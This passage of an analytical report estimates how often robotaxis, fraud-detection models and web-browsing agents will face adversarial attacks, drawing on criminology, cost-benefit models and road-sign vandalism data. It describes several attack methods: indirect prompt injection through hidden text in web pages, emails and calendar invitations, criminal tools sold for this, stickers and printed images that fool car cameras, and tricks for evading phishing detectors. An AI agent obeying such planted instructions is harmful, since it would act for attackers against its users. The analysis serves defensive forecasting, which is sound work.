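Situational crime prevention turns this analysis into measures that an operator can take. Ronald Clarke developed it on the premise that offenders respond to their immediate surroundings. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, trace its development into 25 techniques. These aim to raise the effort or risk of a crime, reduce its rewards, avoid provoking people, or remove their excuses. They point out that much of computer security already fits the scheme. For example, patching software raises the effort, and users who report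 bad content act like neighbours who watch a street.

Computer security has traditionally concentrated on making attacks harder, and the other techniques suggest cheaper options for AI. An agent's developer can reduce the reward for hijacking it by limiting how many emails it sends in an hour. A robotaxi company can avoid provoking people by stopping its cars from blocking driveways. Many site owners plant hidden instructions to protect their content, so a crawler that respects an ordinary opt-out notice removes one of their reasons for doing so. Forecasters should state which measures they assume, because an operator who adds one after reading the forecast may change the attack rate.

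### Rating three systems

The ratings below show how much each element favours an attacker. "High" for ease of fooling means the target has little inertia, and "high" for weak protection means guardians, handlers and managers do little to prevent attacks. The ratings are judgements from the evidence so far, and an operator with better records should replace them with its own.

| Element | Robotaxi | Fraud model | Web-browsing agent |
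|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Medium | High | Medium |
| Value | Medium | High | Medium |
| Ease of fooling | Medium | Medium | High |
| Visibility | High | Medium | Medium |
| Access | High | High | High |
| Weak protection | Low | Medium | High |

In the robotaxi case, the attacker places or alters something so that the car misreads the scene. The car is conspicuous and drives on public roads, so it is high in both visibility and access. *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*, a University of California policy brief, likewise concludes that the most practical threats are physical attacks that need no access to the vehicle's internal systems.

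Motive is harder to rate. Aragon Research's *When Robotaxis Get Attacked* reports that people destroyed at least five Waymo cars during unrest in Los Angeles, and suggests that robotaxis attract anger as symbols of big technology companies, lost jobs and surveillance. Waymo had no reason to think the protests were about its cars. The source is an analyst's blog, and destroying a car is not an adversarial attack because it doesn't manipulate what the car perceives, but the incident is evidence that hostile people can reach the cars. To justify a medium rating, an operator would need reports of people deliberately interfering with the car's perception, with some record of why they did it.

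Value is rated medium because stopping a car can win a protester attention but earns a thief no money. Videos that attackers post afterwards would be good evidence of what they wanted. The evidence for ease of fooling is the operator's own road tests, because results varied so widely among the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested. Protection looks strong because the car films anyone who comes near it, but it is weaker than the table suggests if police identify few of the vandals recorded or if attackers act in a crowd.

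A fraudster attacks the **fraud model** by adjusting a payment until the model approves it, for example by splitting a large purchase into small ones. People already do this for a living and each success brings goods or money, so motive and value are both high. The evidence would be chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them) and runs of declined payments that differ only slightly.

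Access to a fraud-detection model at checkout is high because anyone with a stolen card number can use the page. A count of new accounts and cards per day would confirm this. Visibility is medium because fraudsters never see the model but do see whether a payment goes through. Visibility would be higher if criminal forums discussed how a particular shop makes its decisions. A tester can use fraud from the past month to measure how easily the model is fooled, which depends on how quickly the company retrains it. Analysts and cardholders catch much of the fraud, but often after the goods have shipped, so the usual delay between payment and detection would be a fair measure of protection.

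Anyone who can publish a web page or post a comment can put text in front of a web-browsing agent. The agent can mistake that text for instructions, so it also rates high on ease of fooling, though tests on the whole product could change that rating. The user is the main guardian but usually isn't watching while the agent works. A developer could check the guardian rating by logging the share of the agent's actions that a user sees before they take effect.

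Visibility is medium because site owners can see automated visits in their server logs but may not know which agent came or what it is allowed to do. A survey of what owners can learn from those logs would test this rating. Motive is also medium, because many of the people who now plant instructions want to protect their own pages. Sorting planted texts by purpose would show how many are meant to steal. Value depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can send email can leak private information, but one that could also spend money would deserve a high rating.

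For operators of comparable size, the theory therefore predicts the most attempts per organisation-year against the fraud model, fewer against the web-browsing agent and the fewest against the robotaxi. Fraudsters have to get past the model to be paid, whereas most website owners can earn money without redirecting an agent. Someone who wants to fool a robotaxi has to stand in the street near several cameras, generally for no money. This ranking doesn't account for harm, and one successful attack on a robotaxi could do far more harm than a thousand fraudulent payments.

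The top two systems rank close together, and the agent could take first place if it were allowed to spend money. The robotaxi could also move up quickly if a protest movement began fooling the cars as a tactic, since it mainly lacks motivated attackers.

### What criminologists expect for automated vehicles

Criminologists have looked closely at systems of this kind only in vehicles, so their work offers a partial check on the robotaxi's place. Brown, Johnson and Tuptuk (2025), in *A scoping study*, collected 70 news articles about crimes involving connected and automated vehicles, 12 academic articles on such crimes, and 64 papers on security attacks, 35 of which were surveys. From these they listed 22 threats. Experts at a two-day workshop added six more and rated all 28 on expected harm, achievability, frequency and how easy the threat would be to defeat.

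The top-rated threats were illegal transportation, theft of vehicles, theft of parts, ransom and vandalism. Most of these are ordinary crimes with obvious motives. This fits the idea that people who target a robotaxi will mostly have goals other than making it misread a sign. The ratings do not show which threats will be attempted most often, because they combine frequency with harm, and the frequencies are expert opinion about vehicles that are still rare on most roads.

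*Risk analysis for forecasting cyberattacks against connected and autonomous vehicles* (Meyer, Elvik and Johnsson, 2021), a study from the EU-funded LEVITATE project, develops six scenarios: joyriding, kidnapping, domestic abuse, manipulation of the autopilot, a large accident and paralysis of the whole transport system. It concludes that eliminating such attacks may be impossible, and so recommends measures that limit the damage, such as protecting occupants in a crash and making disabled vehicles easier to move.

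Scenarios help a forecaster decide which events to define, but they don't show how often those events will happen. An engineer might well have missed the domestic abuse scenario, in which the offender may know the victim's movements and passwords, so access and guardianship are quite different from those in an attack by a stranger. Criminals could also use a driverless car to commit crimes and stay anonymous, according to a summary of the study by Connected Automated Driving, a website on automated vehicles. In the theory's terms, taking out the driver removes a guardian from every car and, when the car is the tool, also removes the person a witness might have recognised.

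Jay Kennedy, Thomas Holt and Betty Cheng applied routine activity theory to vehicle hacking in *Automotive cybersecurity* (2019). Michigan State University (2019), where Holt was a professor of criminal justice, gave the example of a driver plugging a phone into a car's USB port, which can give a hacker a way into both. The danger is greater for Android users who install apps from unverified sites. This is much like the change in routine activity that Cohen and Felson described, because a convenient daily habit brings a target within reach. Holt called for more "software guardians", according to SciTechDaily. Most of this concerns breaking into a car's computers, which is a different offence from fooling its cameras and needs different skills.

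*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, another University of California report, comes closest to the attacks in question. It presents the first quantitative risk assessment of physical adversarial attacks on automated vehicles. Its premise is that a highly successful attack may still pose little real risk, because attackers may avoid methods that others would easily notice, that cost too much or that are hard to set up. These considerations are much like guardianship and inertia, although the report approaches them from engineering.

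### Whether the theory works online

The theory explains crime by people and things meeting in one place at one time, but the fraud model and the web-browsing agent have no physical location. Majid Yar's *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'* (2005) centres its objection on this problem. Burglary follows patterns because burglars work near where they live and spend time, and homes are empty at predictable hours. On the internet, every target is about equally near to every offender, and some people are online at any hour. Yar thought that offenders, targets and guardians all had workable equivalents online, but that without stable distances and schedules to shape how they meet, the theory loses much of its ability to predict where crime will happen.

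One reply is that a network can serve as a place. Eck and Clarke argued in 2003 that offenders and targets can meet through a postal system, a telephone line or a computer network, each of which has somebody managing it. In a 2011 study of online stalking, Bradford Reyns, Billy Henson and Bonnie Fisher argued that the two need not be present at the same time, since the victim can open a threatening message later. Ife and colleagues go further and propose the "cyberplace", defined by its location, state and function, so that analysts can look for websites and services that attract crime as they would look for dangerous street corners.

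These replies work well for AI agents. A dishonest advertiser may post a job months before an agent reads it. The two never meet, but the agent finds the text on a jobs board, which has a function and a moderator. The same delay occurs on a street, where a sticker stays on a sign long after the person who put it there has left. In both cases, a guardian who watches only the AI system is too late to see the offender, so it may be better to watch the jobs board or the sign.

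Yar's point still applies to the fraud model. Attackers can reach it from anywhere at any hour, so distance and daily routine do little to predict which company's model will attract the most attempts. The forecaster has to rely on the four elements of suitability, which have a mixed record.

Leukfeldt tested three of them (value, visibility and accessibility) on a 2011 Dutch victim survey combined with government records of income and savings. Of 9,163 internet users, 53 (0.6%) had lost money to phishing in the past year, while 16.7% had noticed malicious software on their computers. The analysis used thirty variables covering these three factors and each person's background.

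| Element | Phishing | Malicious software |
|---|---|---|
| Value | No effect of income or savings | People with lower incomes had more infections |
| Visibility | Almost no effect | More infections among people who downloaded, played games, shopped or browsed more |
| Accessibility | No effect | More infections among users of Windows and Firefox; no effect of virus scanners |

Richer people were no more likely to be victims of phishing or malware. Leukfeldt's explanation is that phishing gangs send as many emails as they can and target whoever answers. Malware writers prefer popular software because it offers more potential victims, and popular websites because many people visit them. Leukfeldt concluded that the owners of such sites, whom Eck would call place managers, should bear much of the responsibility for protection.

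Leukfeldt and Yar ran a wider test in *Applying Routine Activity Theory to Cybercrime* (2016), using Dutch survey data on six offences, from hacking to online threats. Visibility clearly mattered. Accessibility and people's own precautions mattered for only some offences, while value and technical protection had almost no effect.

The null results are weak evidence that a variable has no effect, because an analysis of only 53 phishing victims with thirty variables could miss a moderate one. The finding on virus scanners is also ambiguous, because a scanner may prevent some infections while alerting its owner to others, and people may install one after an infection. These surveys also count victims, so they mix the attempt rate with the success rate. If a gang emails everyone in the country, everyone faces the same attempt rate, and the survey mostly measures who fell for it.

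The results on value are also narrower than a forecaster needs, because they only compare rich and poor people facing the same crime. Phishers write emails about bank accounts rather than library cards, even though they do not check each person's savings. Value may therefore have a large effect on which kinds of AI system people attack and a small effect on which company's version they hit. When attackers plant text on public web pages, trying one more agent takes almost no extra effort, so having users who are not rich gives a developer little reason to expect fewer attacks. The number of people who use the agent is probably a better predictor of attacks than their wealth.

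### From a ranking to a rate

Given this record, the theory supports a rough ranking when systems differ sharply on something basic, such as whether anyone gains from an attack or whether outsiders can reach the model. The fraud model and the robotaxi differ in this way, which supports ranking the fraud model higher. The case for ranking the fraud model above the web-browsing agent is much weaker. A forecaster who gave the first ranking an 85% chance of being right might give the second 60%.

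It is tempting to get a number by scoring the ratings. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the ratings for the three systems give:

| System | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | 15 | 216 |
| Web-browsing agent | 15 | 216 |
| Robotaxi | 13 | 72 |

The fraud model and the agent tie because a strong motive counts as much as an easily fooled model in the scoring. Letting the agent spend money would raise its value rating to high and put it ahead, with a score of 16 by addition or 324 by multiplication. The robotaxi looks nearly as exposed as the others when the ratings are added, but gets a third of their score when they are multiplied. Multiplication is closer to the theory, in which a crime cannot happen if any one condition is missing. But Cohen and Felson never claimed that a high rating is three times a low one, and the motive to attack one system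 could be ten thousand times the motive to attack another.

Estimating attack rates from a ranking requires at least one observed rate. The fraud-detection vendor in the earlier example logged 600 attempts in a year. If the ranking is right, a similar company running web-browsing agents should expect fewer than 600, but the actual number could be 500 or five.

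## Comparing the attack with cheaper ways to the same end

Routine activity theory looks at who might attack a target and how easily, but an offender who finds a suitable target may have a simpler way to get the same thing. A forecaster who ignores the simpler ways will expect too many elaborate attacks. For someone who weighs costs against benefits, an attack is worth making only if

pG − C − qF > 0

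Here p is the chance that the attack works, G is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of getting caught, and F is the cost of the punishment. The left side must also be higher for the attack than for the attacker's best alternative.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) uses a simpler condition for criminals who want money: their average gain must exceed their cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning stolen access into cash. Cashing out can be the hardest part. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the money and send it on irreversibly. Each mule is useful only once or twice. An attacker who gets a bank password from a web-browsing agent therefore still has to cash out before earning anything.

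### A sticker against a bag

Suppose somebody wants driverless cars to run a particular stop sign and values that result at $1,000 (all figures here are invented). They could design an optimised sticker, download a published design, or put a bag over the sign. Designing the sticker takes 40 hours at $50 an hour, and printing it costs $20. The chance of getting caught is 2% with a sticker and 4% with a bag, which is easier to notice, and the punishment is as bad as losing $5,000.

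| | Sticker designed from scratch | Sticker from a published design | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of working | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Expected gain | $500 | $500 | $950 |
| Cost | $2,020 | $20 | $15 |
| Expected punishment | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Net gain | −$1,620 | $380 | $735 |

This attacker would gain from using the published sticker design, but not from designing a sticker from scratch. A forecaster who checked only whether the net gain was positive would therefore expect people to use the published design. But using a bag has nearly twice the net gain, so this attacker uses a bag. Attacking many signs with the same design would not make the sticker the better choice, because the design is already counted as free in the middle column.

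The published sticker would be a better choice than the bag if road crews removed bags so quickly that the bags worked less than about 60% of the time. It would also suit an attacker who wanted human drivers to keep stopping, since people can still read the sign. The attempt rate for optimised stickers therefore depends on how many people have a purpose that a bag cannot serve, and there are probably few of them.

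### The argument from the stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues suggested putting a bag over a road sign, knocking it over, or covering it with a picture of another sign. None of these methods requires knowledge of machine learning. Knocking the sign over also works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle alteration may fail when the light changes.

Gilmer and colleagues added that cars have to cope with missing and misleading signs even when nobody attacks them. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they need, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A carmaker has to build controls that keep the car safe when it misses a sign or detects a false one, and those controls also reduce what an attacker gains by putting a sticker on a sign. They therefore doubted the value of a classifier that resists tiny alterations but reads ordinary signs less well.

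Researchers have designed patterned glasses that make a face recognition system identify the wearer as somebody else. At a checkpoint with a guard as well as a camera, an intruder would do better with a high-quality mask that fools both.

The argument is weaker where the attacker has to get past the model. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to avoid the software that detects copyrighted video. Pirates do attack this software, but they do it by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, since their viewers will accept a worse image.

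The effect on a forecast depends on what attackers do instead of an optimised attack. Under the broad definition, a bag counts as an adversarial attack if the person who put it there meant to fool driverless cars. If attackers use bags instead of stickers, the number of optimised attacks falls but the total stays the same. The total falls only if they leave the AI system alone, for example by stealing parcels from doorsteps instead of diverting a delivery robot.

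### What real attackers did in three cases

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for the same pattern in company records and a public contest.

The first case is Facebook's defence against spam. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link has to get through four layers. The first blocks automated activity, the second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, and this is where Facebook mainly uses the kind of deep-learning model that researchers attack. The attackers Facebook describes rely on bots, fake or compromised accounts and stolen access tokens. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and sending thousands of test posts to find out would trigger the first layer. An optimised attack therefore takes far more effort than the computation alone.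 The case describes the defences in detail but doesn't count the methods spammers tried.

In the second case, a security company's phishing detector used image classifiers to spot fake login pages. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that looked like possible adversarial examples, roughly 2%. The most common tricks were changing the style of the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the name or the logo. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

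The researchers thought gradient computations were unlikely to have produced these pages, but they could not rule it out, because a finished page seldom shows how it was made. In their slides for the 2023 talk, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so it would have missed any attack good enough to get a page confidently classified as harmless. The study is strong evidence that crude attacks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

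The third case is a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could query the detectors as often as they liked, but fewer queries meant a better rank. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector.

| Rank | Queries | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two Kaspersky scientists, finished on day 42 |
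| 2 | 343 | No published method |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries it makes, and the winners made the fewest. A criminal would probably prefer the third-placed method, which took one person less than two weeks, or the fourth-placed method if nobody limited the queries. The winners had planned to copy the detectors and attack the copies, but this needs many queries, so they changed the pages' code by hand using their knowledge of phishing. They also held back to watch their rivals, so they worked for less than the full 42 days. Contestants faced no punishment and had no easier crime to turn to, so the contest is better evidence of how much effort these attacks take than of whether criminals would choose them.

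Few researchers measure the cost of an attack. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, three gave a figure in dollars, and none of the three included people's time. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious signature in common, rather than optimising an adversarial example.

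*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It describes blind changes, which need no queries or knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack. It cites the earlier work for this rather than adding new observations.

### Why attacks that take effort for each victim stay rare

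Criminals who want money also have to choose between attacking many people cheaply and attacking a few carefully. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims costs much less than twice as much. Spam is scalable, unlike an attack that takes an hour of work per victim.

In one documented campaign, spammers sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If they only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. Somebody who spent an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people for that money. The spammers reach about 900,000 times as many. To earn as much, the careful attacker needs

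(ratio of success rates) × (ratio of values per victim) ≥ ratio of people reached

In one experiment, 72% of people fell for phishing emails written for them personally, compared with 16% for generic ones. If that 4.5-fold advantage were the only one, each victim would have to be worth about 200,000 times as much as a spammer's victim. The required value falls sharply when the mass attack succeeds less often. One spam campaign infected about four computers for every million emails. Compared with that campaign, a careful attack that worked half the time would need victims worth only about seven times as much.

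A targeted attack can therefore pay when a few people are worth far more than everyone else and the attacker can identify them, which is hard. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. Herley's later paper shows that the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among good targets than among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it, even after decades of medical research.

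Physical attacks have the same difficulty, because getting close to a million people takes far more effort than getting close to one. Someone who puts stickers on signs has to visit each sign, and the thousandth takes about as much effort as the first. Each sticker reaches every passing car, but most of those cars may have human drivers or a different vision system. Hidden text on a web page is much more like spam, since reaching more readers takes almost no extra effort. This suggests that mass attacks on web-browsing agents are plausible, while financially motivated attacks on robotaxis should be few and aimed at particular passengers or cargo.

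Scalable attacks have drawbacks too. They are easy to notice, so they attract defenders and competing criminals, and the competition lowers the value of each stolen password or hijacked computer. Defenders can also make an attack less scalable by varying each copy of a system, so that the attacker has to repeat some of the work for every target. A company that gives all its customers an identical model makes attacks more scalable.

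Herley's account covers only crime for profit. Some attackers with other motives need only one victim to make the effort worthwhile. An abusive partner already knows which car to attack, and a protester may be satisfied with one video of a robotaxi making a mistake.

### Scoring attacks by cost and ease

Trishna Chakraborty and Alfred Chen tried to turn these considerations into scores in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*. They reviewed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorted the physical attacks in them into eight kinds to estimate how likely people are to use each kind in real life.

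They list seven metrics: the attacker's knowledge, effectiveness, robustness to conditions such as weather, ease of deployment, stealth, cost, and how realistic the tests were. So far they have scored only ease of deployment, stealth and cost. They give each a score of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with higher scores favouring the attacker, and multiply the three scores.

| Attack | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Cost | Score |
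|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed picture of a real object | High | High | Low | 1.00 |
| Patch or sticker on an object | High | Medium | Low | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering an object | Medium | Medium | Low | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | High | High | High | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Low | Low | Medium | 0.07 |
| Projected light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
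| Sound aimed at the camera | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |

Laser attacks have high success rates in tests but rank near the bottom. One laser rig costs about $10,000 and includes an oscilloscope, an amplifier, lenses and a system for tracking the car's camera. It is hard to carry and visible to everyone on the street. A printed picture of something like a pedestrian ranks at the top, since an attacker could pass it off as a roadside advertisement. Anyone with a printer can make one, and the attack needs no optimisation, which fits the argument from the stop sign.

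The order is sensible, but the numbers are Chakraborty and Chen's own judgements, which they call subjective, and they say that a user study is needed to find the real values. Small changes in these judgements can also noticeably change the ranking. The 3D object would rise from fourth place to a tie for second if its cost were rated medium instead of high. The lowest possible score is 1/27, so the scheme can never rate a laser attack as more than 27 times less likely than a printed picture, though the true ratio could be in the thousands. The scheme also leaves out motive and effectiveness, so an attack that never works could rank first.

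*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a way to score attacks on any machine-learning system. The system's owner picks a type of attacker and answers a questionnaire about what that attacker could do, such as how easily they could change the model's inputs, and how much damage would follow. Software then combines the attack's feasibility, its success rate in published research and the severity of its effects into a score from 0 to 10.

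One of the six test cases was a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site, with an attacker who poses as a buyer. The top attack, which scored 5.984, was to submit many versions of a review and watch which ones the site displays near the top. Designing reviews on a substitute model came second with 5.593, and slowing the system down came third with 2.849. If retraining the model on attacked examples cut the success rate of the top two attacks to 30%, their scores would fall below 2 and the slowdown attack would rank first. The system's owner could use the new ranking to decide what to fix next.

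The scheme's validation tested whether people agreed with it. Owners endorsed the rankings, and three experts gave an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy, but the experts had already seen the scores they were judging. Nobody compared the scores with recorded attacks. A language model extracted the success rates from laboratory papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. The impact formula as printed would give more severe attacks lower scores, contrary to the paper's explanation, so it needs correcting before reuse.

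Shapira and colleagues put feasibility on a logarithmic scale and then rescale it to run from 0 to 1 across the attacks under comparison, so an attack that scores 6 is not necessarily twice as likely as one that scores 3. Their score also includes the severity of the damage, but it does not measure how many people want to carry out the attack. Both schemes produce judgements rather than observed rates. They can help an operator decide which attacks to look for in its logs, and the operator can then use the logs to check whether the ranking was right.

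### When the attacker's costs fall

These arguments depend on what attacks cost now, and AI is making many of them cheaper. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled people has long protected less valuable targets, because attackers either focused on a few rich victims or used generic tools on everybody. AI agents can work on thousands of unusual systems at once, so an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail.

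For example, suppose an attacker would gain $200 by fooling a small shop's chatbot, and 1% of attempts succeed. The expected gain is $2 per attempt, too little to justify an hour of skilled work. If an AI agent can make each attempt for 50 cents, attacking this shop and thousands like it becomes profitable. In Herley's terms, AI can turn an attack that needs effort for each victim into a scalable one.

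*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* is a position paper about hacking software and contains no count of attacks. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model in which AI raises the chance of success per dollar spent on an attack. It expects AI to help defenders too, but more slowly. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025) judged that its own AI-driven attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but expected that to change soon because the cost of running a model of a given ability had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years.

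Criminals have been slower to change than this reasoning might suggest. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that they mostly use AI to speed up routine tasks, such as drafting phishing messages, and have not made the expected move to fully autonomous hacking. This follows from the inequality if AI also makes the old crimes cheaper. In the stop-sign example, the bag would still be the better option even if AI designed the sticker for free.

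Attackers can also now buy some tools instead of building them. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described criminals on closed forums advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions for AI agents. One sample email contained white text on a white background. A calendar invitation could reach an agent before the agent's owner accepted it, because the mail program automatically added it to the calendar.

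An advertisement doesn't show how many people have bought a tool or whether it works. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that agents would obey the instructions in one of the sample PDFs. It suspects that attackers have little reason to change much while tricking people still works so well. Proofpoint sells email security, so it has no commercial reason to play down the threat, and its doubts deserve some weight.

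But one email can try to trick both people and agents, so an attacker doesn't always have to choose between them. Suppose a phisher sends 100,000 emails a month and earns $5,000 from 100 victims, at $50 each. Adding hidden instructions costs another $150 a month, which three extra victims would cover. If 10,000 of the recipients use an agent that reads their mail, the instructions need to work on only 0.03% of them. The main risk is that hidden text makes the emails easier to filter, and losing 3% of the existing victims would cost another $150. Forecasters should therefore expect prompt injection to spread sooner where criminals can add it to an existing attack, such as phishing, than where they would have to give up an attack that already works.

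## Taking rates from sabotage of road signs, cameras and sensors

Weighing what attackers stand to gain and lose helps predict which attack they will choose, but forecasters also need a starting rate, and few people have recorded physical attacks on AI systems. People have damaged road signs and cameras for decades, and road agencies and police have counted some of these cases. Forecasters can use them as a reference class, a set of comparable past cases whose known rate serves as a first estimate.

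The comparison works best for attacks that somebody has to carry out in person. An attacker who wants to put a misleading sticker on a stop sign has to travel to it, do the work without anyone intervening, and get away, just like someone who wants to paint or shoot the sign.

Even so, a borrowed rate can be badly wrong. People often steal or damage signs for reasons unrelated to how cars read them, such as decorating a bedroom. Road agencies count signs that are too damaged to use, whereas a count of attacks should include failed attempts and stickers that leave a sign readable to people. The next inspector will notice a missing sign, but a car that misreads a slightly altered one may leave no record of the tampering.

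### How often people damage road signs

One of the few field counts of sign damage comes from North Carolina, where Rasdorf, Hummer and colleagues rode with state sign crews as they inspected 1,681 signs at night (*Designing an Efficient Nighttime Sign Inspection Procedure to Ensure Motorist Safety*, 2006). They estimated that damage made 2.37% of signs unfit for use each year. That total includes 1.3% damaged by vandals, 0.9% by natural causes such as storms and tree sap, and 0.17% by both.

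Crews inspect interstates every year, other primary roads every two years and secondary roads every three. Damage on a secondary road could therefore be up to three years old, and the researchers allowed for this when they calculated the yearly rate. After the adjustment, the 1.3% is equivalent to 22 signs. The rate also varied from place to place. One coastal division had no vandalised signs out of 122, while another had the equivalent of 4 out of 159, or 2.5%.

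The figure leaves out a good deal of damage. The researchers did their fieldwork in late winter and spring, after crews had already replaced most of the signs that hunters had shot. Crews also replace stolen and flattened signs between inspections. Rasdorf and colleagues calculated from the state's spending that it had replaced about 67,000 signs in 2005, or 6.9% of the total. They estimated that crews replace 2.4% of all signs each year outside the inspection process, almost always because of human damage. Some of that damage is accidental, from cars and mowers, so deliberate damage probably forces the replacement of between 1.3% and 3.9% of signs each year.

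Two other sources give a rough check on that range. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Countermeasures for Sign Vandalism* (1986) reports that vandalism causes 30% of sign repairs and replacements on average. The Wyoming Department of Transportation's *Sign vandalism costs Wyoming taxpayers, compromises highway safety* (2024) reports that 108 of the 476 signs (23%) that one district was due to replace or upgrade were missing, vandalised or destroyed. Both percentages are shares of signs needing work, not of all signs. If other states replace signs as often as North Carolina does, they imply that people ruin or steal about 2.1% and 1.6% of all signs a year, respectively.

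The Federal Highway Administration repeats an estimate that vandals damage one sign in ten each year, and Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* describes the same figure as a belief about Iowa. That is more than the share of signs North Carolina replaces for all reasons combined. The estimate could still be right if most vandalism is too minor to repair, but a forecaster should not use it without knowing who produced it and what they counted. The manual's national cost estimates range from $50 million to $2 billion a year, which shows how poor the records were.

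Utah has a much larger survey, but it measures something else. For Khalilikhah and Heaslip (2017), in *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers*, a vehicle carrying cameras and laser sensors recorded more than 97,000 signs along state routes and interstates in 2012. An operator looked through the pictures and marked damaged signs, and about 1,500 (1.5%) turned out to be vandalised. This is the share of signs in a vandalised state at one time, which depends on how long damaged signs stay up:

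share vandalised now = yearly rate × average years before repair

The yearly rate is 1.5% if Utah takes a year to repair a vandalised sign, and 0.5% if it takes three years.

Signs on quiet roads are also vandalised more often. In Utah, 2.15% of rural signs were vandalised, compared with 0.88% of urban ones. A robotaxi company that operates only in cities should therefore start its estimate below the state average, by about 40% if Utah is typical.

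### What vandals do to signs, and why

In North Carolina, paintballs accounted for about 66% of the vandalised signs, gunshots for 26% and eggs for 8%. In Iowa, Harris's *Engineering Study for Reducing Sign Vandalism* (1992) found that 38% of vandalised signs were broken, 34% stolen, 11% shot, 6% pulled out of the ground and 2% painted. Part of the difference comes from the method, because a crew inspecting the signs still in place will tend to miss stolen ones.

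Almost all of this damage is crude, and most of it would confuse both people and machines. For example, a paintball can make a sign unreadable at night to drivers and cameras alike. In Iowa, 78% of the vandalised signs were broken, stolen or pulled out, which is closer to hiding a sign than to creating a false one. These records are therefore weak evidence of how often people would try to make a car detect a speed limit that does not exist.

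People who took or shot at road signs gave reasons unrelated to misleading traffic. In a 1985 survey of 506 Iowa students, 20% had been in a group that took a sign and 14% in a group that shot at one. In a 1992 telephone survey of 194 college students, 22% of the men and 5% of the women had been involved in stealing a sign. The most common reason was that they liked the sign's message and wanted it in their room. Opportunity also mattered. The four months of the main hunting season accounted for about 52% of the signs shot in five Iowa counties.

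None of these students would count under the rule for adversarial attacks, because they had no AI system in mind. The sign figures are better evidence of how often strangers interfere with unguarded roadside objects than of how often they attack AI systems. If one in a thousand of the people who ruin signs wanted to fool cars, North Carolina's rate of 1.3% a year would imply 13 attacks per million sign-years. The rate could be higher, since someone who would never shoot a sign might still enjoy tricking a robotaxi, but an estimate above 1.3% would need evidence that such people exist.

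A vehicle passes many signs, so its rate of encountering vandalised ones can be high even when the rate per sign is low. A delivery vehicle whose regular routes pass 200 signs would encounter two or three newly vandalised ones a year.

### Campaigns, laws and taller posts

Wisconsin recorded 8,556 cases of sign vandalism on its 11,400 miles of state highways in 1975. The next year it ran a public information campaign, made it illegal to possess a traffic sign, and held an amnesty month in which people returned 2,500 stolen signs. Cases fell by 57% to 3,661. From 1977 to 1982 they averaged 2,738 a year, 68% below the 1975 level, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

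The lasting fall is better evidence than the first year's drop. Harris writes that the campaign followed a rash of vandalism, so 1975 may have been unusually bad, and cases might have fallen somewhat without a campaign. But one bad year can't easily explain six years at a third of the old level. Wisconsin did everything at about the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of the posters from that of the law.

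Iowa copied the campaign, sending brochures, posters and bumper stickers to more than 200 school districts between 1987 and 1990, but Harris found no appreciable reduction in what vandalism cost the counties. Iowa did not make its law on possessing signs stricter until the 1990s. The first known prosecution under the new law, of an organisation with about 40 signs, ended in a suspended $2,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. The stricter law may have been the part that worked in Wisconsin, though the cost of vandalism, used to judge Iowa's campaign, is also a cruder measure than the number of cases.

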